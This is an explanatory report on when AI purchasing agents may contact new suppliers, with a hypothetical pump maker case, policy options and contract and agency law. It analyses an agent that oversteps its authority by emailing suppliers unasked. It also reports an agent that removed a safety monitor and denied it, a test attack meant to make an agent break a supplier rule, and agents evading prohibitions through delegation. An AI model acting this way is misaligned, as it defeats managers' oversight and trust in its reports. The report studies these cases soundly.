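# When an AI purchasing agent may approach new suppliers, and when managers must be involved

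## How AI agents take part in buying from suppliers

Procurement is the work of buying what a company needs from other companies: parts, raw materials, software, freight, cleaning. Larger firms employ buyers to do this and set rules on how much each buyer may spend and with whom. AI agents now do part of this work. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser or an ordering system. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), Kuo Zhang, president of the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com, distinguishes the agent from the model inside it. Zhang writes that a model can reason but cannot by itself call a supplier or follow up on a container that missed its ship. According to Zhang, it also needs a "harness", the software that gives it tools and memory, and context about what counts as a good outcome in the trade.

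An agent's tools determine what it can do. For example, an agent with an email account can write to any supplier. Its authority, meaning what the company permits it to do on the company's behalf, may be much narrower. A manager oversees the agent, is responsible for the purchase, and can approve or stop it.

### The stages of a purchase, and where agents work

A purchase may begin when stock runs low or a supplier raises its price. Someone then has to work out what the company wants, how much and by when. *How AI agents are transforming procurement*, by the consultancy PwC, describes agents that turn a colleague's loose request into a structured one, check it against purchasing policy and look for an existing contract that covers it. PwC estimates that agents can partly automate about 80% of this intake work.

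The buyer then searches for a supplier. Most buyers start with an approved-supplier list, which names the suppliers a company has already checked and cleared for orders, and look elsewhere only if none of them is suitable. The buyer sends a new supplier a first enquiry, a short message asking whether it makes the product. The two are now in exploratory talks, exchanges in which neither side intends to be bound. If the answer is promising, the buyer sends a request for quotation, which asks the supplier to state its price and terms for a described purchase.

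Alibaba.com sells an agent for all of this, the Accio Sourcing Toolkit, which Digital Commerce 360 (2026) covered in July. It starts from a target price, a lead time and a specification, then identifies matching suppliers, contacts several at once, compares their offers and asks them for missing details, day and night. It writes through the marketplace's messaging system, and by email if the user authorises that. Alibaba said in April that more than 230,000 businesses had deployed its agent teams, but those teams do many kinds of business task, so presumably fewer businesses use them to find suppliers.

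*AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) includes a more modest account from Jenson G Sam, an analyst who handled quotations for a US client. Sam said AI took over a real part of the job. From a part number alone, it could identify the manufacturer, extract specifications from datasheets and check several distributors' listings. Sam still had to ask a person why a price had changed since the last quote.

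Buyers can negotiate sample costs, production times, minimum quantities and shipping terms as well as price, and Alibaba's agent can use the best terms from one supplier as a reference point in its talks with the others. Companies vary a good deal in how much of the bargaining they leave to software. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, AI also negotiates, but a human expert approves the final agreement. By July 2026, both companies and the telecoms operator Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to agree binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

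Agents also help people who do the talking themselves. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement startup Lio, gave an example on a podcast in October 2026, according to 鲍, in *a16z对话*. A supplier says that oil has gone up 10% and asks for 10% more. Lio's system points out during the meeting that oil-based material makes up only 30% of the part, so that a rise of about 4% would be fair. (Strict proportion gives 3%.)

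Before placing a first order, a careful company checks whether a new supplier is sound, whether its goods meet the specification, and whether it can deliver. Software vendors leave the decision at the end of this stage to a person. ServiceNow's product documentation page *Supplier approval AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that identifies whether a request is to activate or reject a supplier, then asks the user to confirm before it changes the supplier's status. Some of what a buyer needs to know at this stage isn't in any database. Cengiz Gezer, who has spent 25 years placing foreign buyers in Chinese factories, gave Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman two examples: whether the quoted grade of material matches the mill's certificate, and whether another customer has already booked the factory's capacity.

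The next step is the contract or order, the clearest example of a commitment, which is a promise, order or disclosure that the company cannot take back without cost or legal liability. A company can also commit itself well before anyone signs. Alibaba's agent cannot submit prices, commercial terms or purchase orders until the user approves them, and the user must explicitly confirm each payment.

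Payment is the last step in a purchase. Somebody compares the invoice with the order and the contract, and software does a lot of this work because it is routine. BCG's *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026) describes a tool that spots overcharges and drafts the letter claiming the money back. BCG puts the gain from this tool, its own product, at 0.5% to 1% of the spending on which claims are possible.

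### How many companies let agents act alone

BCG also surveyed more than 200 technology buyers and chief information officers in 2026, and sorted their agents into three modes. In the most cautious mode, the agent only recommends. In the middle mode, the agent does the work, but a manager must approve significant decisions before it acts on them. In the most autonomous mode, the agent decides and acts alone within boundaries the company has set. BCG found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. When asked what holds them back, 71% named trust in autonomous decisions and 53% named accountability for what agents do.

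Two other forms of human involvement are lighter than approval. Notification is a message telling the manager about a step, which goes ahead without waiting for an answer. In escalation, the agent or the software around it passes a decision to the manager because the agent is not authorized to make it.

Mehta (2026), in *Autonomous Negotiation Is Already Here. Are Your Buyers Ready?*, writes on the blog of Zycus, a procurement software vendor, that agents already initiate contact with suppliers and run competitive bidding for small purchases at a growing number of large businesses. Zycus also publicises a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders, conducted by the research firm Foundry, in which 82% were open to agents negotiating purchases for them but only 6% had built agents that do this. Both can be true, since 6% of large companies is still a fair number of companies, but the survey is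 the better guide to what a typical buyer does today. Russian companies seem similarly cautious. More than 75% of those surveyed by the tender platform TenderPro would not consider giving AI the full purchasing cycle, according to CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (2026).

In March and April 2026, the research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives at organisations with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Gibson (2026) reports in *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* that only 18% said their organisation had fully defined when AI can operate alone and when a human must approve. This was the lowest score of the seven preparations Gartner asked about. Most had started on a strategy, a roadmap and rules for their data. At about four in five of the organisations surveyed, an agent that meets an unforeseen case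 may therefore have no complete rule to follow.

The same executives said that AI delivers less value in purchasing costs than in other areas. BCG's respondents likewise reported speed and saved labour more often than better negotiation results. Both findings are reasons to be cautious about the savings that vendors and consultancies advertise, such as BCG's "up to 4%" from a negotiation assistant.

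### Why small purchases went first

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, and hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it saved. For example, a buyer who gets 1.5% off a $20,000 contract saves $300, but may spend two days doing it. Software can negotiate the same contract for almost nothing. Procurement staff call these purchases "tail spend", after the long tail of a chart that ranks suppliers by size.

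In a pilot, Walmart invited about 100 small suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot and reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, according to Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023). Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and got longer to pay. The chatbot's maker, Pactum, later advertised an average saving of 3% and talks with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. The 2023 reporting said roughly 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human buyer. Pactum's *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) puts that share at 85% and reports 10,000 simultaneous negotiations. The pilot's 1.5% saving is a more cautious figure to plan with than the advertised 3%.

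An agent's mistakes also do less damage when purchases are small. Keil argues that even an imperfect negotiating agent carries almost no risk because, he says, big firms otherwise don't negotiate purchases under $50,000 at all. He is selling such an agent, but his argument is reasonable for routine repeat purchases. SAP, which sells business software, reports that some companies already let agents agree terms on their own for purchases such as office supplies and landscaping.

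Companies delegate larger purchases later and in stages. According to Keil, nobody hands over a fully autonomous negotiation on the first day. Lio's customers begin with deals of $10,000 or $20,000, in which the agent proposes each move and a person confirms it. As trust grows, they reportedly let the agent negotiate alone, first over a few thousand dollars and then over tens and even hundreds of thousands. In doing so, each customer raises its delegation threshold, the limit in money, risk or kind of action beyond which a step needs approval. The technology does not determine this limit, so each company has to choose its own.

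Before a Pactum agent's first conversation with a supplier, the customer's procurement team defines price thresholds, ranges for other terms and a strategy. Anything outside these limits goes to a buyer. This works well when the company already knows which suppliers the agent will talk to and about what, but it is less helpful when the agent decides on its own to approach a new supplier.

### The pump maker

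A hypothetical pump maker spends $180,000 a year on seals, the rings that stop liquid leaking out along a pump's shaft, and buys them all from one supplier. That supplier announces a 9% price rise, which would cost the company another $16,200 a year.

The company's purchasing agent may place orders of up to $10,000 with suppliers on the approved-supplier list. Its instructions neither tell it to look for new suppliers nor forbid it. The manager is busy that week. Without being asked, the agent writes to three seal makers the company has never dealt with.

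One of them offers a price 12% below the old price. At present volumes, the seals would cost $158,400 a year, $21,600 less than before the rise and $37,800 less than after it. In return, the supplier wants the company's yearly volumes, drawings of the pump parts the seal has to fit, and a promise to buy from it for 12 months.

This purchase is too large and too important to count as tail spend. It is well above $50,000, the amount below which Keil says big firms do not bother to negotiate, and a pump is useless without a working seal. The agent's $10,000 limit also gives it little guidance. The emails cost nothing, so the agent has not exceeded the limit by sending them, and the drawings have no price to compare with it. The 12-month promise would be almost sixteen times the limit, and the agent may not order even one seal from the new supplier because that supplier is not on the approved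 list.

From the first email to a signed order there are nine steps:

1. The agent emails three new suppliers and asks whether they make seals of this kind.
2. The agent sends each of them a request for quotation, with sizes, material and a rough quantity.
3. The suppliers quote. One offers 12% below the old price and states its three conditions.
4. The agent tells that supplier how many seals the company buys in a year.
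5. The agent sends the drawings.
6. The agent and the supplier bargain over price, delivery times and payment terms.
7. The company tests samples, checks the supplier and puts it on the approved-supplier list.
8. The company promises to buy its seals from the supplier for 12 months.
9. The company signs the first order and sends it.

By the time the manager next has a free hour, the agent has taken steps 1 and 2 on its own, and the offer from step 3 is in the agent's mailbox.

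## What an agent may do without being asked

The pump maker's agent wrote to the three seal makers without being told to. To judge whether it went too far, it helps to separate what the agent can do, what the company permits, and who decided when to act.

### Ability, authority and initiative

The pump maker's agent has an email account for chasing late deliveries. It could use this account to contact any seal maker, but it may not have the authority to do so. An agent shows initiative when it, rather than a person, decides that a step should happen now.

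Whether an agent acts on its own initiative is separate from whether it has authority to act. Suppose a company lets its agent ask approved suppliers about delivery dates whenever it sees fit. If the agent does this unprompted, it acts on its own initiative and with full authority. Now suppose a junior engineer who has no say over purchasing tells the agent to order from an unlisted supplier. If the agent obeys, it acts with neither initiative nor authority. So we can't tell whether the company permitted the three emails just from the fact that nobody asked for them.

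People often treat what an agent can do as what it may do, because nobody has written down its authority. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain that development teams bury decisions about what an agent may do in prompts and tool definitions. They want teams to treat these decisions as requirements and settle them before the agent starts work. At the pump maker, someone connected the agent to email and probably never considered whom it might write to. The seal makers know even less about the agent's permissions. What they may reasonably infer about its authority from its emails is a separate legal matter, known as apparent authority.

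### Where authority can come from

An explicit instruction is the clearest source of permission. If the manager writes "ask these three firms whether they make a 40 mm seal", the agent may ask them.

An instruction also authorizes the steps it reasonably implies. A manager who says "get me three quotes for seals" has permitted the agent to email suppliers for quotes. If the approved-supplier list has only one seal maker, the manager has probably also permitted emails to firms outside the list, since the agent could not get three quotes otherwise.

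A standing goal, such as "keep seal costs down", is much vaguer because it names a result and leaves the means open. It also stays in force for months. An agent with this goal could respond to a price rise by asking the current supplier to reconsider, buying a year's stock before the rise takes effect, or signing with a cheaper firm whose seals leak. Nobody who sets such a goal means to permit all of that. The goal gives the agent a reason to act, but the agent still needs some idea of which means the company accepts.

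The pump maker allows its agent to order from approved suppliers, which implies that the agent may also write to them about prices and dates. This doesn't imply permission to write to anyone else, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the approved list governs orders, not enquiries.

The only remaining basis for the first email is a standing goal. If the company gave the agent one, the email serves it, and a short question is about the mildest way to pursue it. Otherwise, the agent supplied the goal itself and nothing authorizes the email. The agent's authority is therefore weak at best, and anyone defending it has to argue that the email was so harmless and useful that it needed no clearer permission.

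### The argument for unasked contact

The first argument for letting an agent approach new suppliers without being asked is that an enquiry binds neither side. The main objection is that this depends on the wording and on what the supplier reasonably believes. For example, a message that says "we are moving our seal business and would like it to be you" goes beyond an enquiry.

An enquiry also takes the pump maker very little time or money, since it only has to send three emails and read the answers. But a supplier's staff may spend hours on a quotation. A seal maker that receives the email can also guess that the pump maker is unhappy with its present supplier, and the present supplier may hear about the enquiry.

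The company can end talks with a supplier at any time, and the agent can stop writing if the answers are disappointing. But stopping does not undo what has already happened. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, lists sending an email alongside deleting a file as an action that can be difficult or impossible to reverse (OpenAI, 2025).

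Finally, waiting for a manager can cost the pump maker money. The price rise costs it about $310 a week, and the gap between the raised price and the best quotation is about $730 a week. These are upper limits, because the company loses the money only if the talks lead to a contract and the wait delays it. While waiting, the agent can read the seal makers' public catalogues, which requires no contact with them.

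Even if all four claims are true, they show only that the emails did little harm and might do some good, not that the company permitted them. To show permission, the argument also needs the premise that an agent may take any step its manager would have agreed to if asked. This premise has some support, since most managers would probably agree to three polite emails, and every question takes up some of their time.

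However, the agent has to guess the manager's answer, and it may know less than the manager. The manager may be in talks with the present supplier about withdrawing the price rise, or one of the three seal makers may belong to a competitor. An agent that reads only the order history and the price list would miss both facts, either of which would have led the manager to say no.

The argument also gets weaker as the talks go on. It is strongest for a one-line question. A request for quotation reveals sizes and a rough quantity, and the supplier's staff must spend time answering it. Once the agent has sent drawings, the company can still end the talks, but it can't take back what the drawings revealed.

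### What developers tell their models

The underlying model's developer also has a view on when an agent should take initiative, and trains the model to follow it. OpenAI's published rules are directly relevant to the missing premise.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI required an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understood. The scope covered which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects, such as sending emails, were acceptable, and when it had to pause for approval. The agent had to stay within this scope even when going outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would bring much better results, the agent was to tell the user and ask for one.

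OpenAI gave the example of a user having difficulties with a colleague. The model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its own. The comparison with the pump maker is imperfect, because a seal maker's sales desk exists to receive messages from strangers. But OpenAI also stated a general rule that a model should not pursue goals in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. "Keep seal costs down" doesn't dictate an email to a new firm, since the agent could bargain with the current supplier.

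OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the old and reports that the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity the user might want. A cheaper seal maker is such an opportunity. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Read alone, this might seem to favour the pump maker's agent, but the announcement also says that models need to stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

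Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns the model against treating its forecast of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. This comes close to rejecting the premise that an agent may do whatever its manager would have agreed to. The agent may predict that the manager would say yes, but it should still ask.

A company can change some of this for its own agents. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In the same revision, OpenAI expanded its guidance on side effects and moved the main rule on them from the "root" level, which no customer can override, to the "user" level, which a customer can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change. In purchasing it seems reasonable, because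 a company that wants its agent to approach new suppliers can say so in one sentence. The pump maker's instructions don't address this, so they don't override the rule.

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character presumably leaves more to the model's sense of what a conscientious buyer would do. Conscientious buyers could easily disagree about the three emails, so a company that uses Claude has at least as much reason to state its own rule.

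Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to do more. Constantin adds that one of those agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

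### Contact only approved suppliers

A company that writes its own rule on contacting suppliers has roughly three policies to choose from. The strictest lets the agent contact only suppliers on the approved list. The best argument for this policy is that anyone can check the list to see whether the agent has followed it. The agent also doesn't have to judge tone, confidentiality or what the manager would want. And because the company has already vetted every firm the agent talks to, a fraudster who poses as a cheap new supplier gets no reply.

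In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tried this rule on Flowr, a system of four agents that forecasts demand, orders goods, deals with suppliers and restocks distribution centres for supermarket chains. They put the company's rules in each agent's prompt. Before any consequential step, the agent had to name its intended step, review the rules that applied and reason about whether they allowed it. It then had to proceed, correct itself or escalate to a person. One rule allowed agents to contact only suppliers in a register of verified firms.

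In one scenario, a user's message prompted the agent that deals with suppliers to plan to contact a firm outside the register. The agent checked this plan against the rule, concluded that a verified supplier could do the same job, and turned to the nearest one. Bandara and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with different wordings, and the agent decided correctly nine times. In the other run, it found the right rule and recognised the conflict, but its reasoning still led to the wrong decision. The check added 0.9 seconds on average.

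The researchers wrote the user's message as an attack meant to make the agent break the rule, so the scenario tests whether an agent resists manipulation. The pump maker's agent faced no attacker and was pursuing a plausible interest of its company. An agent may find it harder to drop its own helpful-looking idea than to resist an attack. Ten runs in one supermarket workflow also cannot give a reliable failure rate. Bandara and colleagues recommend a second, deterministic check where a company needs certainty. Such a check is easy to build for a rule about contact, because the mail server can refuse to send to any address that isn't on the list.

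The scenario was also convenient because a verified supplier could do the job. If the pump maker's present supplier is the only seal maker on the list, an agent that turns to the nearest approved supplier will end up back at the company that has just raised its price. Under the strict policy, the manager could then miss a possible saving, unless the agent may at least tell them that other seal makers exist.

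Bandara and colleagues base their rule on the supply and compliance risks that unverified suppliers bring. Those risks are a strong reason to restrict orders, but a much weaker reason to forbid an agent from asking a firm whether it makes seals.

### Contact anyone unless forbidden

The most permissive policy lets the agent write to any supplier unless an instruction forbids it. The best argument for this policy is that nobody can list the useful contacts in advance, and companies buy sourcing agents partly to find suppliers they don't know about. Probably nobody would be surprised if a human buyer rang three seal makers to ask for a price.

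A human buyer, though, makes a few such calls a week and knows a good deal about the company that nobody has written down. An agent can write to 300 firms in an afternoon, and this policy allows it to unless somebody has forbidden it. Most organisations in Gartner's survey had not fully defined when AI may act alone, so at many of them an agent would be allowed to do this only because nobody had thought to forbid it.

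An agent can also work around a list of prohibitions. If the company forbids its agent to email a certain firm, the agent might reach that firm through a marketplace's messaging system or ask another agent to write. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI tells its models in the revised Spec not to get around restrictions by delegation or indirect action. A company can give its agent the same instruction, but it would still have to foresee every contact it wants to prevent. A list of prohibitions suits cheap, standard goods, for which the buyer has no secrets and no supplier relationship worth protecting, but it is poorly suited to shaft seals that have to fit the company's own pump parts.

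### Contact within limits declared in advance

The remaining policy allows new contacts within limits that the company writes down beforehand. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend it most fully in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that having a person approve each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, but that a person who reviews only the overall pattern may learn of harm too late. They propose anticipatory oversight, which moves much of the human work to before the agent acts. A manager sets the terms, the agent works within them, and the manager then inspects the results and revises the terms for the next round.

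They call the written terms a "normative agenda" and say that it usually contains four kinds of content. For the pump maker's seals, the entries might look like this:

| Content of the agenda | Possible entry for the pump maker |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep seal costs down, but put quality and secure supply first. |
| Boundaries of authority | Ask up to five new seal makers a year for prices. Give sizes and material, but no drawings, yearly volumes or supplier names. |
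| Considerations to weigh | The company values its present supplier. Suppliers' time is worth something, so ask only when a purchase is realistic. |
| Triggers for escalation | Ask the manager if a supplier wants drawings or a promise, or if the case is unlike earlier ones. |

With this agenda in place, the agent could have taken steps 1 and 2 without asking anyone. It would have had to stop at step 3, when the supplier stated its conditions.

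Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, but after a week it has mostly turned away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring students and would never have approved this pattern. The agent also forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague has a good reason to see it, until half a dozen people have a copy. A purchasing agent could circulate the pump maker's drawings in a similar way, one justified email at a time. Checking each email separately would miss this problem, so the agent also needs a limit on the total, such as five new firms a year.

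Arora and colleagues propose a simpler format, in which the company sorts actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, may only propose advisory actions for a person to approve, and may never take prohibited actions, even if told to. In their hospital example, an agent reads patients' charts by itself, drafts discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and never signs a discharge order. The pump maker could let its agent send first enquiries by itself but require approval before it releases drawings. Arora and colleagues also want the company to specify when the agent must give up, because otherwise it may keep trying. For example, the agent should not send a third email to a seal maker that has ignored two.

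Neither proposal has experimental results to support it. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account. Arora and colleagues developed their proposal with two experienced practitioners and name trials on real systems as the next step. Ten test runs support the strict list, which gives it slightly more evidence than declared limits have.

A more practical objection is that a busy manager may not write the limits, or may overlook the case that matters. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda will be complete. They expect a person's role to supply many of the defaults, as when a company's confidentiality policy already covers its drawings, and they expect inspection to reveal the gaps. They hold the person who sets the agenda answerable for what the agent does, even if that person was not at fault, because he or she could have taken precautions. They add that written limits achieve nothing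 unless some mechanism makes the agent respond to them. For the five-firm limit, the mail system could count new addresses and hold back any message to a sixth.

The policy still needs a default for cases the limits do not cover, and the sensible default is to ask. In OpenAI's 2025 example of a trip to London, the model lists its assumptions about flights and hotel, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks once whether this is right before it books anything. OpenAI also warned against asking users to confirm trivial steps, because they get into the habit of agreeing to everything. One question about the whole search avoids that. The pump maker's agent could have written: "Our seal supplier is raising its price by 9%. May I ask three other makers for quotes, without sending drawings or volumes?" If the manager had taken a week to answer, the delay would have cost at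 most about $730.

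## When talks become a commitment

The pump maker's first email to a new supplier almost certainly binds neither side, which is one argument for letting an agent send it unasked. Assuming this becomes less safe with each later message, because two companies can make a contract in a short exchange of emails, without a signature page or the word "contract". Courts look at what the supplier could reasonably take the messages to mean and give little weight to what the pump maker privately intended.

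### Offer, acceptance and "subject to contract"

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal that is definite enough to accept and shows that the party making it intends to be bound if the other side agrees. The United Nations convention on international sales of goods would often govern a purchase from a foreign seal maker. Under the convention, a proposal is definite enough if it names the goods and fixes the quantity and price or gives a way to work them out.

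A request for quotation usually isn't an offer, since the buyer only asks for a price and can ignore the answer. But the wording can make it one. In *Harvela v Royal Trust* (1985), the seller of a block of shares invited two rivals to submit sealed bids and promised to accept the higher one. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the seller to that promise. An agent that tells three seal makers "we will order from whoever quotes lowest" risks binding the buyer in the same way.

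The seal maker's quotation may well be an offer, because it states a price and conditions. If the agent replies "Agreed, please go ahead", the pump maker may have accepted everything in the quotation, including the 12-month promise. If the agent replies "Make it 14% and we have a deal", it has made a new offer, which the supplier can accept by saying yes. The agent can reply "Thank you, I will show this to the purchasing manager" without accepting anything.

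The company can be bound to a purchase before every detail is settled. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every US state, a contract for goods can exist even if the parties have left the price open, provided they meant to make a contract and a court has a reasonable basis for a remedy.

A buyer's failure to reply can also help commit it to a deal. A US buyer can usually resist a claim based on an oral contract for goods worth $500 or more if it never signed anything. Between merchants, the buyer loses this defence if it does not object to the supplier's written confirmation within ten days, although the supplier must still prove that there was a deal. German law goes further and generally binds a merchant to the terms of a letter confirming the result of negotiations unless the merchant objects promptly. If the seal maker writes "we confirm our agreement for 12 months"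 and the agent leaves the message in its mailbox instead of passing it to the manager, it could harm the company even if it never agreed to anything.

English lawyers use the phrase "subject to contract" to prevent accidental contracts. While it applies to the talks, there is no contract until both sides sign a formal document, and either may withdraw before then. US courts treat such wording as strong evidence of what the parties intended, so a full sentence such as "We have no agreement until both companies have signed one" is safer there.

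Conduct can override the phrase "subject to contract". In *RTS Flexible Systems v Müller* (2010), the dairy company Müller ordered packaging equipment from RTS for about £1.7 million. Under the draft terms, the contract would take effect only once both sides had signed it. They never signed, but RTS went ahead with the work and Müller made payments. The UK Supreme Court held that the two had a contract and had dropped the signature requirement by their conduct. Even if the pump maker's agent put "subject to contract" in every email, the company could lose that protection once it started taking deliveries.

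### Actual and apparent authority

Even a clear "agreed" from the agent binds the pump maker only if the agent's words count as the company's. Guidance from the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) on legal accountability for AI agents applies the established ideas of actual and apparent authority. A representative has actual authority when the company has expressly or impliedly authorized the act, and apparent authority when the company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the representative is authorized. For an AI agent, Baker McKenzie would therefore look at the permissions, credentials and system access the company gave it, and at how the company presented the agent's authority to the people the agent dealt with.

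The 12-month promise far exceeds the actual authority of the pump maker's agent, but the seal maker has never seen the agent's $10,000 limit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* similarly distinguishes a customer-service chatbot's actual authority, which consists of the scripts and protocols in its program, from its apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe.

Courts have long applied this rule to people. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park* (1964), a property company's board let one director act as managing director although it had never appointed him. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The English Court of Appeal held that the company owed the fees because the board had allowed him to appear to have the job. Similarly, if a buyer exceeds an internal limit, the company can discipline the buyer, but a supplier who reasonably did not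 know about the limit may still have a contract.

It is hard to say how a court would treat the 12-month promise. Some facts favour the supplier: the agent writes from the company's address about the company's seals, nobody steps in while it bargains, and purchasing staff commonly agree to terms of this kind. But the supplier has never dealt with the company, and a year's purchases are more than a routine order. If the agent signs as an "AI purchasing assistant", a careful supplier might ask whether a person has approved the deal. The supplier's case would be stronger if the company had already honoured several of the agent's deals with it. The company could also adopt an unauthorized deal after the fact, for instance if the manager learned of it and accepted the first delivery.

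The pump maker would probably weaken its position by arguing that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense. If the AI agent is only a tool, its email is the pump maker's own, and the supplier may not need to prove that anyone had authority to send it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on the law of AI shopping, raises the related difficulty that an AI agent, if it were a legal agent, could be the user's, the platform's, the retailer's or the developer's.

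A better protection is to tell the supplier about the limit. Every message could end with "This assistant cannot place orders or agree terms. Only a purchase order signed by our purchasing manager commits the company." A supplier that has read this can hardly claim it reasonably believed otherwise.

Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* advises manufacturers to set limits on value, volume and routing changes, and to write them into the contract with the software vendor. This may help a manufacturer recover money from the vendor, but probably not much. According to Foley & Lardner, standard vendor contracts cap liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude consequential losses.

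### Contracts that software makes

US law on automated contracts predates current AI agents. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which most states have adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. New York has its own statute instead, as JD Supra's *New York Embraces Digital Trade Instruments* notes. But the federal E-SIGN Act also stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because electronic agents took part, provided their actions are legally attributable to the party concerned.

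The ordinary rules of offer and acceptance still apply under Section 14, so not every automated message is a promise. The section only stops the pump maker from arguing that there is no contract because no human looked at the deal. The Act's drafters assumed programs would follow preset instructions, but noted in their commentary that autonomous ones might appear within the Act's useful life.

An autonomous agent makes it harder to tell when the company agreed and what it agreed to. An article on Mondaq lists where a user's assent might be found, including the first delegation to the agent, the standing settings, the agent's execution of the deal and the authorization of payment. In the seal purchase, a court might have to decide whether the company agreed through its general permission to buy, a goal such as "keep seal costs down" or the agent's last email. Two companies could agree that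 they have a contract and still dispute its terms.

In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Under article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed its formation. Under article 7, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In the guide, "formation" includes negotiations, so these rules cover an agent's bargaining as well as its final acceptance. The rules do not change agency law.

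UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system produces. An optional article 8 limits this. The supplier cannot rely on an action by the buyer's system if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. A promise to buy seals for 50 years might meet both conditions. The 12-month promise probably would not, because a company that lets software bargain with suppliers can expect it to agree to something, and a one-year deal would give the seal maker no reason to suspect that the buyer did not expect it.

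The law of mistake may not make it easier to get out of a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a technical fault. The exchange reversed them and pleaded mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the contracts stood. It looked at what the programmer had known when writing the relevant program, and found that he had not known of any mistake. Those programs followed fixed rules, and it is less clear whose knowledge a court would examine when a language model writes the message.

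The model law has had little visible effect so far. UNCITRAL's table of enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has columns for its model laws up to 2022 but none for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). Companies can also settle some of these matters by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides draft terms for that purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May. Such terms could help with a regular supplier, but a new supplier has not yet agreed to any.

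### Court rulings on AI systems

Courts have had to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does, but none of the prominent recent rulings concerns a purchasing agent that made a deal with a supplier.

In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep an AI assistant made by Perplexity off its site. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that its users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. By the same reasoning, the pump maker would be the author of its purchasing agent's emails. But the court limited its ruling to access under a computer-crime statute and said it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents.

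A German appeals court in Hamm held two doctors responsible after a chatbot on a cosmetic medical practice's website falsely described them as specialists, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed a further appeal. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence in 2024. Both cases concerned false statements to consumers rather than contracts, but a buyer that tells a supplier "the AI did it" would be making much the same argument. DLA Piper adds that a 2025 California law stops defendants from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused harm autonomously.

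A Chinese ruling seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2025, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if the information was wrong. The user sued the developer, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the court did not treat the promise as an expression of the developer's intention. It reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality and so can't represent anyone else.

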